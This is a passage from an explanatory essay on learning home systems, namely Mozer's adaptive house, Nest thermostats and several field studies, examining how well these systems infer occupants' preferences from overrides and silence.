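In Mozer's description, ACHE starts by assuming the occupant has no preference, so it leaves the light off when somebody first enters a room. If the person turns it on, ACHE learns that their discomfort in the dark costs more than a little electricity, and next time it selects the lowest brightness. Each time the person turns the light up, ACHE chooses a brighter setting for the next visit. The example below uses a lamp with three brightness levels, five-minute visits and an occupant who wants full brightness. All costs are in cents.

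| Visit | Setting chosen | Energy cost | Occupant's response | New estimate for that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 0.00 | Turns it up | 0.30 |
| 2 | Low | 0.02 | Turns it up | 0.32 |
| 3 | Medium | 0.04 | Turns it up | 0.34 |
| 4 | Full | 0.06 | Leaves it alone | 0.06 |

Mozer reports that training takes three or four trials, although the real lights had 16 levels. Climbing one level at a time could take far longer, but the system can also learn from an override about settings it did not try. Someone who raises a lamp from level 3 to level 9 would also have found levels 1 and 2 too dim, and probably levels 4 to 8. The controller can therefore raise the estimated cost of all these levels after one correction.

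When the controller learns this quickly, one exception can lead to several more corrections. Suppose that after the fourth visit, the occupant turns the lamp off to watch a film. The estimate for full brightness jumps from 0.06 to 0.36, the worst in the table, and the controller leaves the room dark on the next visit. If it treats each level separately, the occupant then has to make three more corrections to restore full brightness.

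A lower learning rate would reduce this problem but make the first days more tedious. Better information about what people are doing would help more. The slides mention "lighting moods" as a difficulty and note the value of classifying activities explicitly. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the controller can observe everything relevant and keeps trying every option. The sensors in Mozer's house could detect sound and movement in a room, but not whether the person there wanted to read or watch a film.

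### Testing the occupant

On its own, the method would stop at the first brightness nobody objected to, which might waste energy because the occupant might be equally happy with less light. In 5% of its decisions, ACHE therefore chose a dimmer setting than the one it rated best, which Mozer describes as "testing" the inhabitant. If nobody complained, the estimated cost of the dimmer setting fell, and it eventually became the normal setting.

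The system is slow to dim the lights for someone who does object. In the example, medium brightness has an estimated cost of 0.34 after one override, and it has to fall below 0.06 to replace full brightness. Each test without a complaint removes 30% of the gap between the estimate and the energy cost of 0.04, so this takes eight such tests. The system tests on 5% of visits, so eight tests would take about 160 visits even if they all used medium brightness. A single override after the change would restore full brightness.

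However, the test assumes that people who dislike the dimmed light will turn it back up. If an occupant prefers full brightness but corrects a dim lamp only one time in ten, the chance that they leave the lamp dim in all eight tests is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The controller would then save electricity and record no discomfort, while the occupant would put up with a darker room until they next turned the lamp up.

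Occupants may also fail to notice that the lights are dim. FMLink's *Researchers says FMs can dim lights and nobody will notice* (2005) describes workplace research at the University of California Energy Institute in which most people did not notice slow dimming until the lights had lost about 30% of their output. That figure does not apply directly to ACHE, which chose a light level when someone came in and did not dim the lights gradually. But a person entering a dim room may not notice either, because they have not just seen it brighter.

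Silence from someone who cannot tell the difference is a reasonable basis for saving energy. Agreement is harder to interpret when the options themselves influence people's choices. Logadóttir, Christoffersen and Fotios, in *Investigating the use of an adjustment task*, asked people to set the light level they preferred, using controls with three different ranges. Their choices, in lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface, rose with the range:

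| Range offered (lux) | Preferred level (lux) |
|---|---|
| 21–482 | 337 |
| 38–906 | 523 |
| 72–1,307 | 645 |

The starting level also had a significant effect. Based on this and earlier work, Fotios, Logadóttir and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Using adjustment to define preferred illuminances* that such adjustments have little value for estimating the average light level people prefer. They add that people seem more satisfied when they choose their own level, so a designer who picks the range and starting point carefully could reduce the light and still keep people satisfied.

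ACHE's procedure of starting in darkness and increasing the light probably had this effect. It may have found settings that used little electricity and that Mozer was content with. But he might have been equally content with different settings if ACHE had started at full brightness and dimmed the lights, so the result is better described as a level he accepted than as the level he wanted.

### Predicting the next room

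The lights responded so slowly that someone could be inside a dark room before the lamp came on. Motion-triggered lighting does not work, according to the slides, so Mozer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which empty zones somebody would enter within the next two seconds. It ran four times a second and had 107 inputs: 36 for recent movement, 33 for sound, 20 for the doors, 16 for which zones were occupied and for how long, and two for the time of day. Its eight outputs gave the probability that someone would enter each zone.

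The network could miss an entry into a zone, so that the light came on late, or raise a false alarm, so that a lamp lit an empty room. Nobody had to label these errors, because the house's own record of occupied zones showed within seconds whether a prediction had been right. After a miss, the system could learn to treat the sensor readings from the preceding two seconds as signs of an entry. It retrained the network after every 200 new examples.

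The slides set the cost of either error at 0.1 cents per device, while Mozer's 2005 book chapter about the house gives 1 cent. The higher figure makes a lamp that comes on late as bad as one the occupant has to adjust, rather than a tenth as bad, and gives the system a much stronger reason to light rooms in advance.

ACHE had to infer which zones were occupied. Motion detectors miss people who sit still, so it assumed that a zone stayed occupied until it detected movement in an adjacent zone that had been empty. This rule is sensible for someone who lives alone, but if two people are in the living room and one goes to the kitchen, the rule can count the living room as empty while the other person sits still in it.

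### Heating, tested in simulation

By 1998, the team had tested only the lighting part of the system on a real occupant. They had tested the heating controller in simulation, using records of when Mozer's house was occupied. *The Neurothermostat* (Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, 1997) describes a controller that decides every ten minutes whether to run the furnace. It estimates the cost of every sequence of 12 decisions over the next two hours, carries out the first step of the cheapest and then plans again.

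The team based the price of discomfort on lost work. If a day spent in a house 5 °C too cold costs someone ρ hours of productive time, and they earn $28 an hour, the discomfort in each ten-minute interval is:

28ρ × (10 / 1,440) × (degrees outside the comfort band)² / 25

The comfort band extends 1 °C either side of the preferred 22.5 °C, and an empty house has no discomfort cost. With ρ = 1, an hour at home at 18.5 °C has a discomfort cost of 42 cents. Running the furnace for an hour costs 71 cents.

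Mozer and colleagues compared the controller with three simpler policies. They used eight months of data from the house, which then had a single resident, training the controller on five months at a time and testing it on the next. The mean daily costs combine energy and discomfort:

| Policy | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant 22.5 °C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| 22.5 °C when occupied, 18 °C when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
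| Timetable based on average departure and return times | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The learning controller had the lowest cost at both prices, and the best simple policy cost about 11% more. The timetable did worst, probably because it let the house cool whenever the resident was home at an unusual hour. Mozer and colleagues stress that these are combined costs, so the table does not show how much gas the controller would save.

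The simulation also made the problem easier than in a real house. The outdoor temperature stayed at 0 °C, the controller had a perfect model of how the house warmed and cooled, and the resident always wanted 22.5 °C. The results therefore support predicting when someone will be home, but they provide no evidence about learning what temperature a person wants, because the controller already had that temperature.

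### Living with the results

Mozer's published lighting results cover 24 days, counting only events between seven in the evening and seven in the morning. Energy costs fell fairly steadily, but discomfort costs varied a great deal, partly because a programming error assigned some costs to the wrong decisions. The team corrected the error near event 1,700 without resetting what the system had learned, so any later improvement in discomfort could have come from the correction as well as from further learning. The slides extend the record to about three months and some 8,000 events.

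In the slides, he called ACHE "on balance a win", even as a prototype. He considered daily experience critical for evaluating it, because living with the system forced the team to solve problems that a demonstration could have avoided. These included how to make it work acceptably on the first day, before it had any data, and how much of the past was still relevant for predicting the future.

The verdict depends partly on which tasks Mozer gave the system. He argued for confining it to tasks where errors are trivial to undo, and a wrong light level takes one movement of the hand to correct. He left out music and television because they didn't meet that condition. Someone who dislikes a song has to choose another from hundreds, and the one they want may depend on a mood that no sensor detects. Turning off the wrong song also reveals very little about which one would have been right, whereas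 turning up a lamp shows that the previous level and every level below it were too dim.

Small errors still add up, but the formula counts only those that lead to an override. It adds 1 cent for each correction, whether it is the first of the evening or the tenth, and nothing for time spent waiting in the dark to see whether the light will come on.

### The occupant adapts too

Mozer made his schedule more regular to suit the house, and the slides list "mutual adaptation" among the project's lessons. A regular schedule helps because a house that can predict its occupant's return can be warm by then without heating empty rooms all day.

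*The Neurothermostat* tested how much regularity helps. The team generated artificial schedules, with varying predictability, for a person who went to work, sometimes came home for lunch and occasionally left town. They measured the controller's prediction error relative to the error from assuming that nothing would change, so a score of 1 means the controller did no better than that assumption. The error was 0.02 for a completely fixed schedule, 0.60 for a slightly irregular one and 0.74 for the most irregular. Most of the advantage therefore disappeared with slight irregularity, but the team emphasised the more encouraging finding that even very irregular schedules contain patterns a controller can use.

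When an occupant's habits become more regular, the system's predictions seem more accurate, and the log isn't enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the occupant and how much from the system. Changing habits in exchange for comfort may be fair if the occupant understands the exchange. Mozer knew what the house was predicting and could decide whether a warm living room was worth coming home on time for. Yang and Newman found that owners of Nest thermostats also adapted their behaviour, often with only a partial understanding of how the device worked.

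### Evidence from the designer's own home

The project showed that a person could live for months with lights that learned from ordinary controls, and that a few corrections could be enough to train a room. Before that, one could reasonably doubt that real behaviour was regular enough to learn from, or that an occupant would tolerate the errors. But one house is very little evidence of how often other households would be satisfied.

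Mozer was also an unusual occupant. He wanted the system to succeed, which probably made him more patient with it, and he knew that it learned from every adjustment. That knowledge made him more likely to correct a dim lamp consistently, so leaving the lights alone was probably better evidence of agreement in his house than it would be elsewhere. The 5% tests could work well for him and still leave a less attentive household with lighting it disliked.

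The lighting trial also did not compare ACHE with a simpler system, so it leaves open a question raised in the earlier slides: whether ACHE's complexity was warranted or a simple set of rules would "do 99% of the job". Testing fixed rules for a few weeks and then ACHE for a few weeks would have been a start. Sensory, a company with a home automation research project, helped fund the work alongside public and university grants, and Mozer's university page, *Mike Mozer*, lists him as an adviser to the company. That does not undermine the measurements, but it is another reason to want results from people with no stake in the system, such as the office workers in later tests of learning light controllers.

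Success with lighting is also weak evidence of success with heating. Yang and Newman warn against applying their thermostat findings blindly to lighting, and the same caution applies in reverse. A person sees at once that a room is too dark, and the lamp responds immediately to the switch. A cooling room may take an hour to become uncomfortable and another to warm up after someone turns the dial, by which time that person may have gone to bed.

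## What households say about living with learning thermostats

The Nest thermostat went on sale in October 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It cost $249, compared with $30 to $40 for an ordinary programmable thermostat. Between February and September 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought one. In ten of those households, the primary user also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. Each week, the diarists sent screenshots of the schedule and the Energy History, which shows when the heating or cooling ran, so the researchers could check the diaries against what the thermostat had done.

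These owners were an unusual group, though unlike Mozer they had not built the system they lived with. Of the 19 primary users, 18 were men, and 12 worked in software or in web or interaction design. Most were fairly affluent, as the thermostat's price would suggest. Yang and Newman found some of them by contacting people who had posted publicly about their Nest. They interviewed a second member of the household in only four homes.

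### Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away

Auto-Schedule, one of two features on the first Nest that relied on inference, turned people's temperature changes into a weekly timetable. It took about a week to produce a first version and then kept revising it. The temperature changes were its only evidence of what people wanted. It took no account of who was at home, whether there were guests or how hot it was outside.

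Auto-Away used a motion sensor in the wall unit. If nobody moved within its range for about two hours, the thermostat switched to an energy-saving temperature that the owner had chosen for an empty house. Owners could turn off either feature.

Auto-Schedule could infer the wrong preferences, while Auto-Away could incorrectly detect whether anyone was home. Both errors feel the same to occupants because the room is too hot or too cold and nobody has touched the dial.

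### A visitor, a home worker and a deleted schedule

One owner told Yang and Newman in February 2012 that his Nest worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat learned the change as a daily routine. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said, and he felt he had lost control over it.

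His account closely resembles the example of the host and the stuffy guest, but the visit may not have been the only reason he changed his mind. The weather had also turned from cold to hot between his two interviews, and Google's *Nest thermostat software update history* lists changes to Auto-Away in March 2012 and to both features in April.

Another household had the opposite complaint. They set the thermostat to 75 °F (24 °C) for the evening, and when it later changed the temperature, they called it "arrogant". Turning the dial doesn't tell the thermostat how long the new temperature should last that night or whether it should apply on other days. The daughter's family wanted their change to last only for her visit, while this household wanted theirs to last at least until morning.

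A software developer in Arizona turned off Auto-Away after it let the room heat up to about 80 °F (27 °C) while he was working at home one afternoon. He set the thermostat back to 73 °F (23 °C), but for the next six hours he still walked past it once an hour to make sure it registered him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning the feature off but did not turn it back on, because he expected it to fail again.

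The reverse error was also common. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed at least once to switch on after everyone had left. In one home, the thermostat had sometimes switched to Away in the first weeks while the couple were in, and they had pressed it to show that they were still there. The owner suspected that they had done this too often and had taught it never to switch. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. He had no easy way to tell whether the cause was faulty learning or a badly placed sensor.

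In the third case, an owner tried to correct his thermostat and seems to have stopped it from learning. He had played with the dial constantly in the first week, and the resulting schedule was "all over the map", so he erased it and started again. Later he deleted the temporary changes that the Nest had remembered. The thermostat then stopped adding anything to the schedule, and he had to enter every setting himself. He did not know why, and thought it was probably his fault.

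Google's current rules for older Nests suggest a possible reason. Google says Auto-Schedule keeps learning after people edit the schedule but doesn't change their manual entries. If the 2012 software worked the same way, his corrections may have left it little to change, because the schedule was made up entirely of manual entries.

### How owners corrected it

Owners found several ways to deal with mistaken inferences, each with a drawback.

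| Response | Example from the interviews | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the schedule | An owner rewrote the learned schedule six days after installing the thermostat | The owner does the programming that learning was supposed to replace |
| Rationing changes | An owner limited himself to three adjustments a day | People tolerate temperatures they would otherwise change |
| Monitoring | Owners checked the schedule for odd entries | It works only while people keep checking |
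| Switching a feature off | The home worker disabled Auto-Away | The correct inferences disappear along with the wrong ones |

Rationing adjustments to the dial is a real example of the trade-off that assistance games describe. An owner who knows that the thermostat learns from the dial knows that each adjustment changes both the temperature tonight and the schedule for later. Someone who feels chilly for an hour may therefore leave the dial alone to avoid disrupting the schedule.

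One owner went further and programmed the schedule by hand, so that the Nest would not learn from his family.

### How many were satisfied with the learning

Yang and Newman write that more than half of the participants said the Nest remembered their settings "well enough", but they list only nine of the 23. Eight others said the learning did not work well, and the remaining six appear in neither group. "More than half" is therefore true only of the 17 people they classified. Some of those 17 lived together, so the count by household is eight homes where the learning worked well enough, seven where it worked poorly, and four unclassified.

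The sample is too small to show a clear majority either way. Many of the nine satisfied people had regular routines or kept the temperature steady, while people who often adjusted it to suit the situation tended to have more problems, as one would expect with a system that learns from repetition. The learning worked best for people whose schedules would have been easy to program, and worst for those who might have gained most from a thermostat that adapted to them.

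Several owners were disappointed that the Nest seemed to memorise their adjustments instead of working out a sensible average. One described his schedule as more "crazy and detailed" than it needed to be, and another deleted a series of small changes to stop the temperature moving up and down.

Most participants still liked the Nest overall. They praised its appearance and the phone app, which let them change the temperature without getting out of bed. The app also made the thermostat's mistakes easy to correct, which probably improved people's opinion of the learning. Even people who thought the learning worked poorly usually left it on, as long as it made no drastic changes to the schedule they had set. One of the 19 households had given up its Nest.

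### Exception flagging and two other proposals

Yang and Newman argued that more sensors and better models would not be enough to solve these problems, because some preferences change, some routines are unstable, and some situations are too rare to form a pattern. They proposed three remedies but had not yet built or tested them.

*Exception flagging* lets people mark a change as temporary so that the thermostat doesn't learn from it. The daughter's father could have pressed a "just for now" button when he turned the temperature down. Yang and Newman think this would be simple to build but hard to design well, because people don't always know at the time that an adjustment is exceptional. A visit may last longer than planned, or a change made for one evening may become a habit. People may find it easier to identify exceptions afterwards, but then the system has to find a good time to ask,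 and few people want to review last week's thermostat settings.

Forgotten flags would also mislead the system. In the earlier calculation, one turn-down raised the probability of a lasting preference from 0.2 to 0.67. Suppose the thermostat has a flag button and assumes that people flag 70% of their one-off changes. An unflagged turn-down then looks more deliberate:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.184 = 0.87

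If people flag only 10% of one-off changes, the correct figure is 0.69. The button would have raised the thermostat's confidence while adding little information. The designer has to know how often people respond, just as when interpreting silence after a wrong setting.

*Incidental intelligibility* means explaining the system in small pieces while people are doing something else with it, for example by showing someone who turns the dial which days the new setting will affect. The Nest owners rarely wanted to understand the system or spent time on it unless something had gone wrong, although research on explanations usually assumes that people will do both. The explanation therefore has to be short enough for someone who is not interested, and still useful when that person has a problem months later.

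Under *constrained engagement*, people sometimes have to think about the system, because only they know that someone is pregnant or that five guests are coming to dinner, but there is a limit on how much attention it can demand. A thermostat that asks one question a week is bearable, but a home with fifty such devices would ask about seven a day. Yang and Newman thought the Nest had got this balance "mostly right", since people enjoyed using it and were willing to help it. Their follow-up study gave them reason to revise this judgement.

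### What the Nest does about these problems now

The thermostat in the 2012 study stopped working with Google's apps on 25 October 2025, according to the company's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*. Later models address some but not all of the owners' complaints.

Two evenings can still be enough to change a whole week. Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* gives the rules that the third-generation Nest and the Thermostat E follow after the first week or so:

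| Similar changes on | Days the thermostat changes |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

A guest who stays Friday and Saturday night could therefore change the temperature on every day of the week. The sensitive first week restarts when a household first switches from heating to cooling, so a visit at the start of summer could have even more influence.

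Owners of these models can avoid the problem by turning off Auto-Schedule before guests arrive. Any temperature change then lasts only until the next scheduled one, and the thermostat does not learn it, however often people repeat it. This lets owners treat a whole visit as an exception, but they have to remember to turn Auto-Schedule off beforehand and back on afterward.

The newest model, the fourth generation, can hold a temperature and ignore its schedule for a period the user chooses, up to 24 hours for ordinary temperatures. Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* recommends this for keeping visitors comfortable. A hold would satisfy the household that wanted 75 °F to stay at 75 °F. It may not have helped the daughter's father, because Google does not say whether the thermostat learns from the temperature it is holding. He would also have had to renew the hold every day.

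The fourth generation's Suggestions mode would have protected him better, because the owner has to approve each change to the schedule. It also avoids the main difficulty of exception flagging, which is that someone turning the dial may not know whether tonight is an exception. They probably do know whether to accept a proposal to cool the house every evening.

The same model also incidentally makes its learning a little easier to follow. Google says that when someone adjusts the temperature, the thermostat or the app shows a message that it is learning from the change. Later messages can report that it has updated a preset temperature, or moved or added a scheduled event. With such messages, the owner who did not know why his Nest had stopped learning might at least have noticed when it stopped.

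Home systems can now use more than one motion sensor to detect whether a house is empty. Google's *Learn about presence-based automations* describes combining phone locations with signals, such as a voice command or a change of volume, from devices including speakers, displays and televisions. If the developer in Arizona had shared his phone's location, the thermostat could have detected that he was at his desk. The system may still miss the arrival or departure of anyone who does not share their location.

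### A year or more later

*Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) reports interviews with 15 people from nine of the original households. The interviews took place in August and September 2013, when the households had owned their Nests for 12 to 21 months. Two of the 15 had not taken part before. The other ten households did not take part and may have included some of the least satisfied owners.

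By 2013, interest had faded. Many participants could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the Energy History, and only two said they still paid attention to the Nest to save energy. Most touched it only to change the temperature. Few people still monitored it, although monitoring had been one of the main ways of catching mistakes in 2012.

When the researchers asked participants during the interviews to look at their current schedules and energy records, people in four of the nine households were surprised by what they found. One couple had gone away for a weekend, and the husband had checked on his phone that the thermostat was in Away mode, but the record showed that the cooling had come on while they were gone. In another household, the wife said the Nest knew what temperature they liked at different times of day. Her husband then found that one of their two Nests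 had no schedule at all, although its learning feature was on.

The husband in the first couple and both members of the second were among the nine people who had said in 2012 that the Nest remembered their settings well enough. By 2013 all three were satisfied with thermostats that were not doing what they thought, though the thermostats may have worked properly in 2012. One participant, who had not looked at his schedule for about a year, explained his faith in the device by saying that "it's fancy and it lights up when you put your hand near it".

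Yang and colleagues point out that these people would not have noticed the problems without the interview. This is direct evidence that the absence of an override can reveal very little about what people want. An even clearer example comes from their comparison group of 16 people with ordinary thermostats. One woman forgot to turn her heating back up from 64 °F (18 °C) to her usual 70 °F (21 °C) when she came home, and realised only after her husband remarked on the cold two days in a row. A learning thermostat would have recorded two evenings at 64 °F without a correction, even though the household wanted 70 °F.

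The study suggests that a thermostat should sometimes prompt its owner. It could recommend a change that the owner can accept with one tap, and show what the change would save. It could also let schedules expire after a while, or ask people to choose between the existing schedule and a more efficient one. An expiry date would keep an unnoticed mistake from lasting forever. But the designer still has to decide what happens if nobody responds, and people who have stopped looking at the thermostat may well not respond. These proposals also aim mainly to save energy, so they would not necessarily help the thermostat learn what people want, and could steer people away from it.

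### Five people and 3,059 notifications

*Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system* (Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson, 2017) reports a British study that tested what happens when a heating system often prompts occupants for help. The researchers installed electric heaters, motion sensors and temperature sensors in three homes from February to July 2015. The occupants were Carl, a student living alone, and two couples, Paul and Diane, and John and Mildred (all pseudonyms). Every midnight, the system estimated how likely each room was to be occupied in each ten-minute period and planned that room's heating accordingly. Occupants could change the temperature from a phone app. The researchers told them little about what the system could do.

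The residents noticed the learning mainly when it went wrong. Carl often worked late in the lounge, and when he stopped, the heater kept coming on at two in the morning, so he worked out that the system was following his habits. Paul and Diane once came home to find every heater on, and Paul compared it to walking into the centre of the earth. The residents generally put such episodes down to chance or a fault. Two of the three homes had an app with a graph of predicted temperatures. The graph made no apparent difference to how well people understood the system, but with so few homes, only a very large difference would have been visible.

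The system sent each household an average of 6.8 notifications a day, or 3,059 in total, and people opened about 55 of them (1.8%). Some were reminders to rate how warm they felt. Others asked whether to heat the room when the system detected somebody it had not expected. People answered these questions only 38 times in the whole study, and 84% of the answers were no. John said he ignored the question because he was never thinking about the heating when it arrived.

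The earlier rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing assumed that every question gets an answer. Suppose instead that people answer a fraction *r* of the questions, and that the system does nothing when they don't. With the same symbols as before, the expected cost of asking becomes:

k + (1 − r)pM

Asking is then better than doing nothing only if r × p × M is greater than k. With the heating values of M = 4 and k = 1, people would have to answer more than a quarter of the questions even if the system were certain that they wanted the change. This threshold is somewhat too strict, because ignoring a notification is less trouble than answering it. But at a response rate near 1.8%, questions would hardly ever change the outcome even if they were no trouble at all.

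The result is only a mild warning for designs such as the Nest's Suggestions mode. A thermostat that occasionally proposes a schedule change is less tiresome than one that sends seven messages a day, and people may answer questions about their routine more readily than questions about a single room. Kruusimagi and colleagues recommend asking rarely, and only when the person has a reason to care. For example, someone running late would want to know that the heating is about to start in their empty house.

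They also recommend learning from what people do unprompted, and relying on occupants to change the heating if it is unsuitable. The Nest follow-up shows the limits of this advice, because people notice when every heater is on as they walk in but don't notice when the cooling runs all weekend while they are away.

Even the changes people made were hard to interpret. Kruusimagi and colleagues matched 174 temperature changes with ratings of how warm the person felt. They estimate that about 70% of changes were made at room temperatures where people would probably feel between slightly cool and slightly warm. These temperatures did not differ significantly from the ones people left alone. Many changes therefore seem to have been attempts to stay comfortable, for example by turning a heater down before the room became too hot. Diane raised the setting by a few degrees when she was cold and lowered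 it once the room warmed up. Neither setting was necessarily the temperature she wanted, so a system that learned her settings would have learned how she operated a heater.

The person who changed the heating was also not always the person who wanted it changed. Diane made most of the changes in her flat, including those Paul asked for. When Carl's partner stayed at his home while he was at work, she texted him if she was cold and he turned up the heating from his phone. The log would have shown these changes as Carl's, even though he was not at home.

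### Asking people as they act

Interviews rely on memory, and people remember unusual or intense events better than ordinary ones and tend to rearrange what they remember into a coherent story. In *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this problem by asking people for their reasons within about an hour of acting. They sent surveys to the phones of adults in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado. Some surveys followed a change to the thermostat, some arrived at random times, and people could also start one themselves. Each survey took less than ten seconds, asked about recent actions such as opening a window, switching on a fan or changing clothes, and invited people to explain them in one line.

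The researchers collected 528 surveys in the autumn of 2023, and 220 of these included a reason. They sorted the reasons into categories without looking at the rest of each survey. A reason could belong to more than one category.

| Reason | Answers (of 220) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling too hot or cold | 118 | "Too cold" |
| Conditions outdoors | 36 | "The sun is setting and it is getting dark and cold" |
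| Another person | 19 | "Wife" |
| Routine | 18 | "Waking up" |
| Some other practical aim | 17 | "Wanted to hear a Zoom call" |
| Unclear | 14 | "Didn't set it right" |
| Money | 1 | "Cost of electricity" |

Discomfort was by far the most common reason people gave for adjusting thermostats, windows, blinds, fans or clothing, but 102 of the 220 answers did not mention an immediate wish to be warmer or cooler. About one answer in twelve mentioned another person. If thermostat changes followed the same pattern, a system that treated every change as the comfort preference of whoever made it would often be wrong. The shares for thermostats alone may differ, however. People gave no reason in more than half of the surveys, and they may have skipped the question most often when the reason was trivial.

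Money came up only once in the survey, although everyone in the Nest study named saving energy as a reason for buying the thermostat. This may be partly because the two groups were different and mild autumn weather gives people little reason to worry about their bills. But people can also want to save money in general and still turn up the heating when they are cold. Yang and colleagues noticed this among the Nest owners, who often chose immediate comfort over savings. People can therefore give different but honest answers in an interview about why they bought a thermostat and in a survey sent just after they used it.

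Pathak and colleagues also cite a 2017 evaluation by the consultancy Navigant, which reported that up to 30% of households override their thermostats when an electricity company adjusts them to reduce demand. This figure is not an error rate for learning thermostats, because the company changes the temperature to protect the grid without trying to work out what anyone wants. An override shows only that people disliked the change. The figure also counts households rather than individual settings.

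### Why these accounts give reasons but not error rates

People can give reasons for their temperature choices that a thermostat's log could not show, such as that a visitor was pregnant or that Carl was heating a room for his partner. Even a few such cases prove that the same log entry can have very different causes. People's accounts of the system itself are less reliable. One owner blamed himself when his Nest stopped learning, and another thought he had taught Auto-Away never to switch on, but both were guessing.

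Even a simple rating can measure something other than what the researcher intended. Kruusimagi and colleagues asked participants to rate how much control they felt they had, from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.3. One participant, Carl, later admitted he had given low scores partly because his earlier scores were low. Another, Diane, said she had once voted that she was not in control when the heating came on unexpectedly, perhaps hoping the vote would have some immediate effect.

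Interviews can't establish a thermostat's error rate, which is the share of its inferences that are mistaken. People report only the mistakes they notice, and the follow-up visits found several that nobody had noticed. People also don't remember the evenings when the temperature was right, so interviews can't establish the total number of inferences either.

The diaries came closest to a rate, with Auto-Away failing to detect an empty home in four households out of ten. But this counts households with at least one failure. Suppose that each household left its home empty 15 times in three weeks and that every absence had the same chance of going undetected. A chance of only 3.3% would then be enough for about 40% of households to have a failure:

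1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁵ ≈ 0.40

The count of four households does not reflect how often Auto-Away failed in each. In one of them, it did not work for several days during the hottest week, and the owner found out only by chance. Yang and Newman do not report how many absences the sensor detected correctly, so the diaries don't show whether the feature rarely failed or was useless in some homes.

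## Field trials of automatic heating in homes

Trials that install different thermostats in different homes can show whether people correct one design more than another, and whether a design changes how much energy a home uses. Interviews with Nest owners could not answer these questions. Most trials measure success by energy use, because a meter keeps recording whether or not anyone notices a mistake. This measure is awkward for a system that tries to learn what people want, since some households want a warmer house, which takes more energy to heat.

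### Three thermostats and a changing price

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann et al., 2016) describes a trial in which 30 British households used one of three thermostats for four weeks in early 2015. To imitate a future energy market, the researchers changed the price of heating every half hour, between 5p and 35p. They gave each household a budget of £100, deducted the cost of each hour the boiler ran, and let the household keep the rest.

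Few people would check a price 48 times a day, so all three thermostats automatically adjusted the temperature to the price. They used different methods to learn how much warmth a household would give up to save money.

| Design | Source of the temperature for each price | Effect of pressing + or − |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Four sliders that the household sets | The setpoint moves by half a degree |
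| Direct learning | A model built from earlier presses | The model updates, and the thermostat heats to its new estimate |
| Indirect learning | The same kind of model | The thermostat heats to the requested temperature for an hour, then returns to the model's estimate |

The direct design treated each press as noisy evidence and updated its estimate by Bayesian inference, so one press might not change the setpoint. One user noticed that changing the temperature by half a degree seemed to take four presses. People with either learning design could open a settings page, where four sliders showed what the thermostat had learned. Moving a slider replaced the learned preferences and erased the history behind them.

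All three designs had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour, and the learning designs did not use it to update their models. Alan and colleagues intended the button for exceptions, so it implemented the exception flagging that Yang and Newman had only proposed. But occupants could use it only to ask for more heat. If a guest found the room stuffy, the host would have had to lower the setpoint, which the thermostat learned from, or switch the heating off in the schedule.

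People also used the button in ordinary situations, not only for exceptions. One user of the indirect design pressed it because the price had fallen to 5p. The thermostat was designed to learn how much she wanted heat at a low price, but using the button kept that evidence out of the model.

The researchers logged every interaction. The figures are averages per household over the four weeks:

| | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
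|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint changes on the home page | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Setpoint changes on the settings page | – | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Schedule changes | 18.2 | 47.8 | 21.8 |
| Boosts | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Spent from the £100 budget | £55 | £55 | £30 |

Households with the direct design changed the setpoint less often than those with the manual one, but they changed the schedule much more. The first four rows add up to 72 actions for the manual design, 75 for direct learning and 57 for indirect learning. Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs. With ten homes in each group, and some households adjusting the heating many times more than others, only a very large difference would have been significant. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the £25 gap in spending comes closest to significance and would be worth testing in a larger trial.

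In interviews with 26 of the households, everyone said they were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf. One man added that it should be "very straightforward for me to override". But he had the manual thermostat, as did a woman who described giving the system orders and letting it do the rest. These two had accepted a machine that carried out rules they had set themselves.

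The only two complaints about wrong temperatures came from people with the direct learning design. One person came home to a house that was much too warm and guessed the thermostat had learned to heat it at that price. The other wanted the house cooler at night and said the thermostat should "let me decide more".

Both complaints arose because the model included only the setpoint and the price, whereas people also chose temperatures according to the weather, who was at home, and whether they were cooking or about to shower. If a household asked for 21 °C at breakfast when the price was 10p, the thermostat would also aim for 21 °C at midnight whenever the price was 10p. More evenings of data would have reduced the model's uncertainty about the effect of price, but it still could not have accounted for people being asleep.

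Automation could also surprise people when it followed their instructions. One woman with the manual design found her house freezing and thought the heating had broken. The price had reached 35p, and the thermostat was following the slider setting she had chosen. She could see the rule that had caused the problem, so she easily corrected it by raising the minimum temperature.

Some people mistakenly thought that their learning thermostat was learning the times of day when they wanted heat. This mistake was more common with the indirect design. Two computer science doctoral students made it, while an antiques dealer with the direct design explained correctly that the thermostat was relating temperature to price. Alan and colleagues suggest that people understand a learning system better when they see what it does with each input. The direct design may have helped in this way, but it did not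 give people the temperature they had just asked for.

### Suggesting a schedule instead of imposing one

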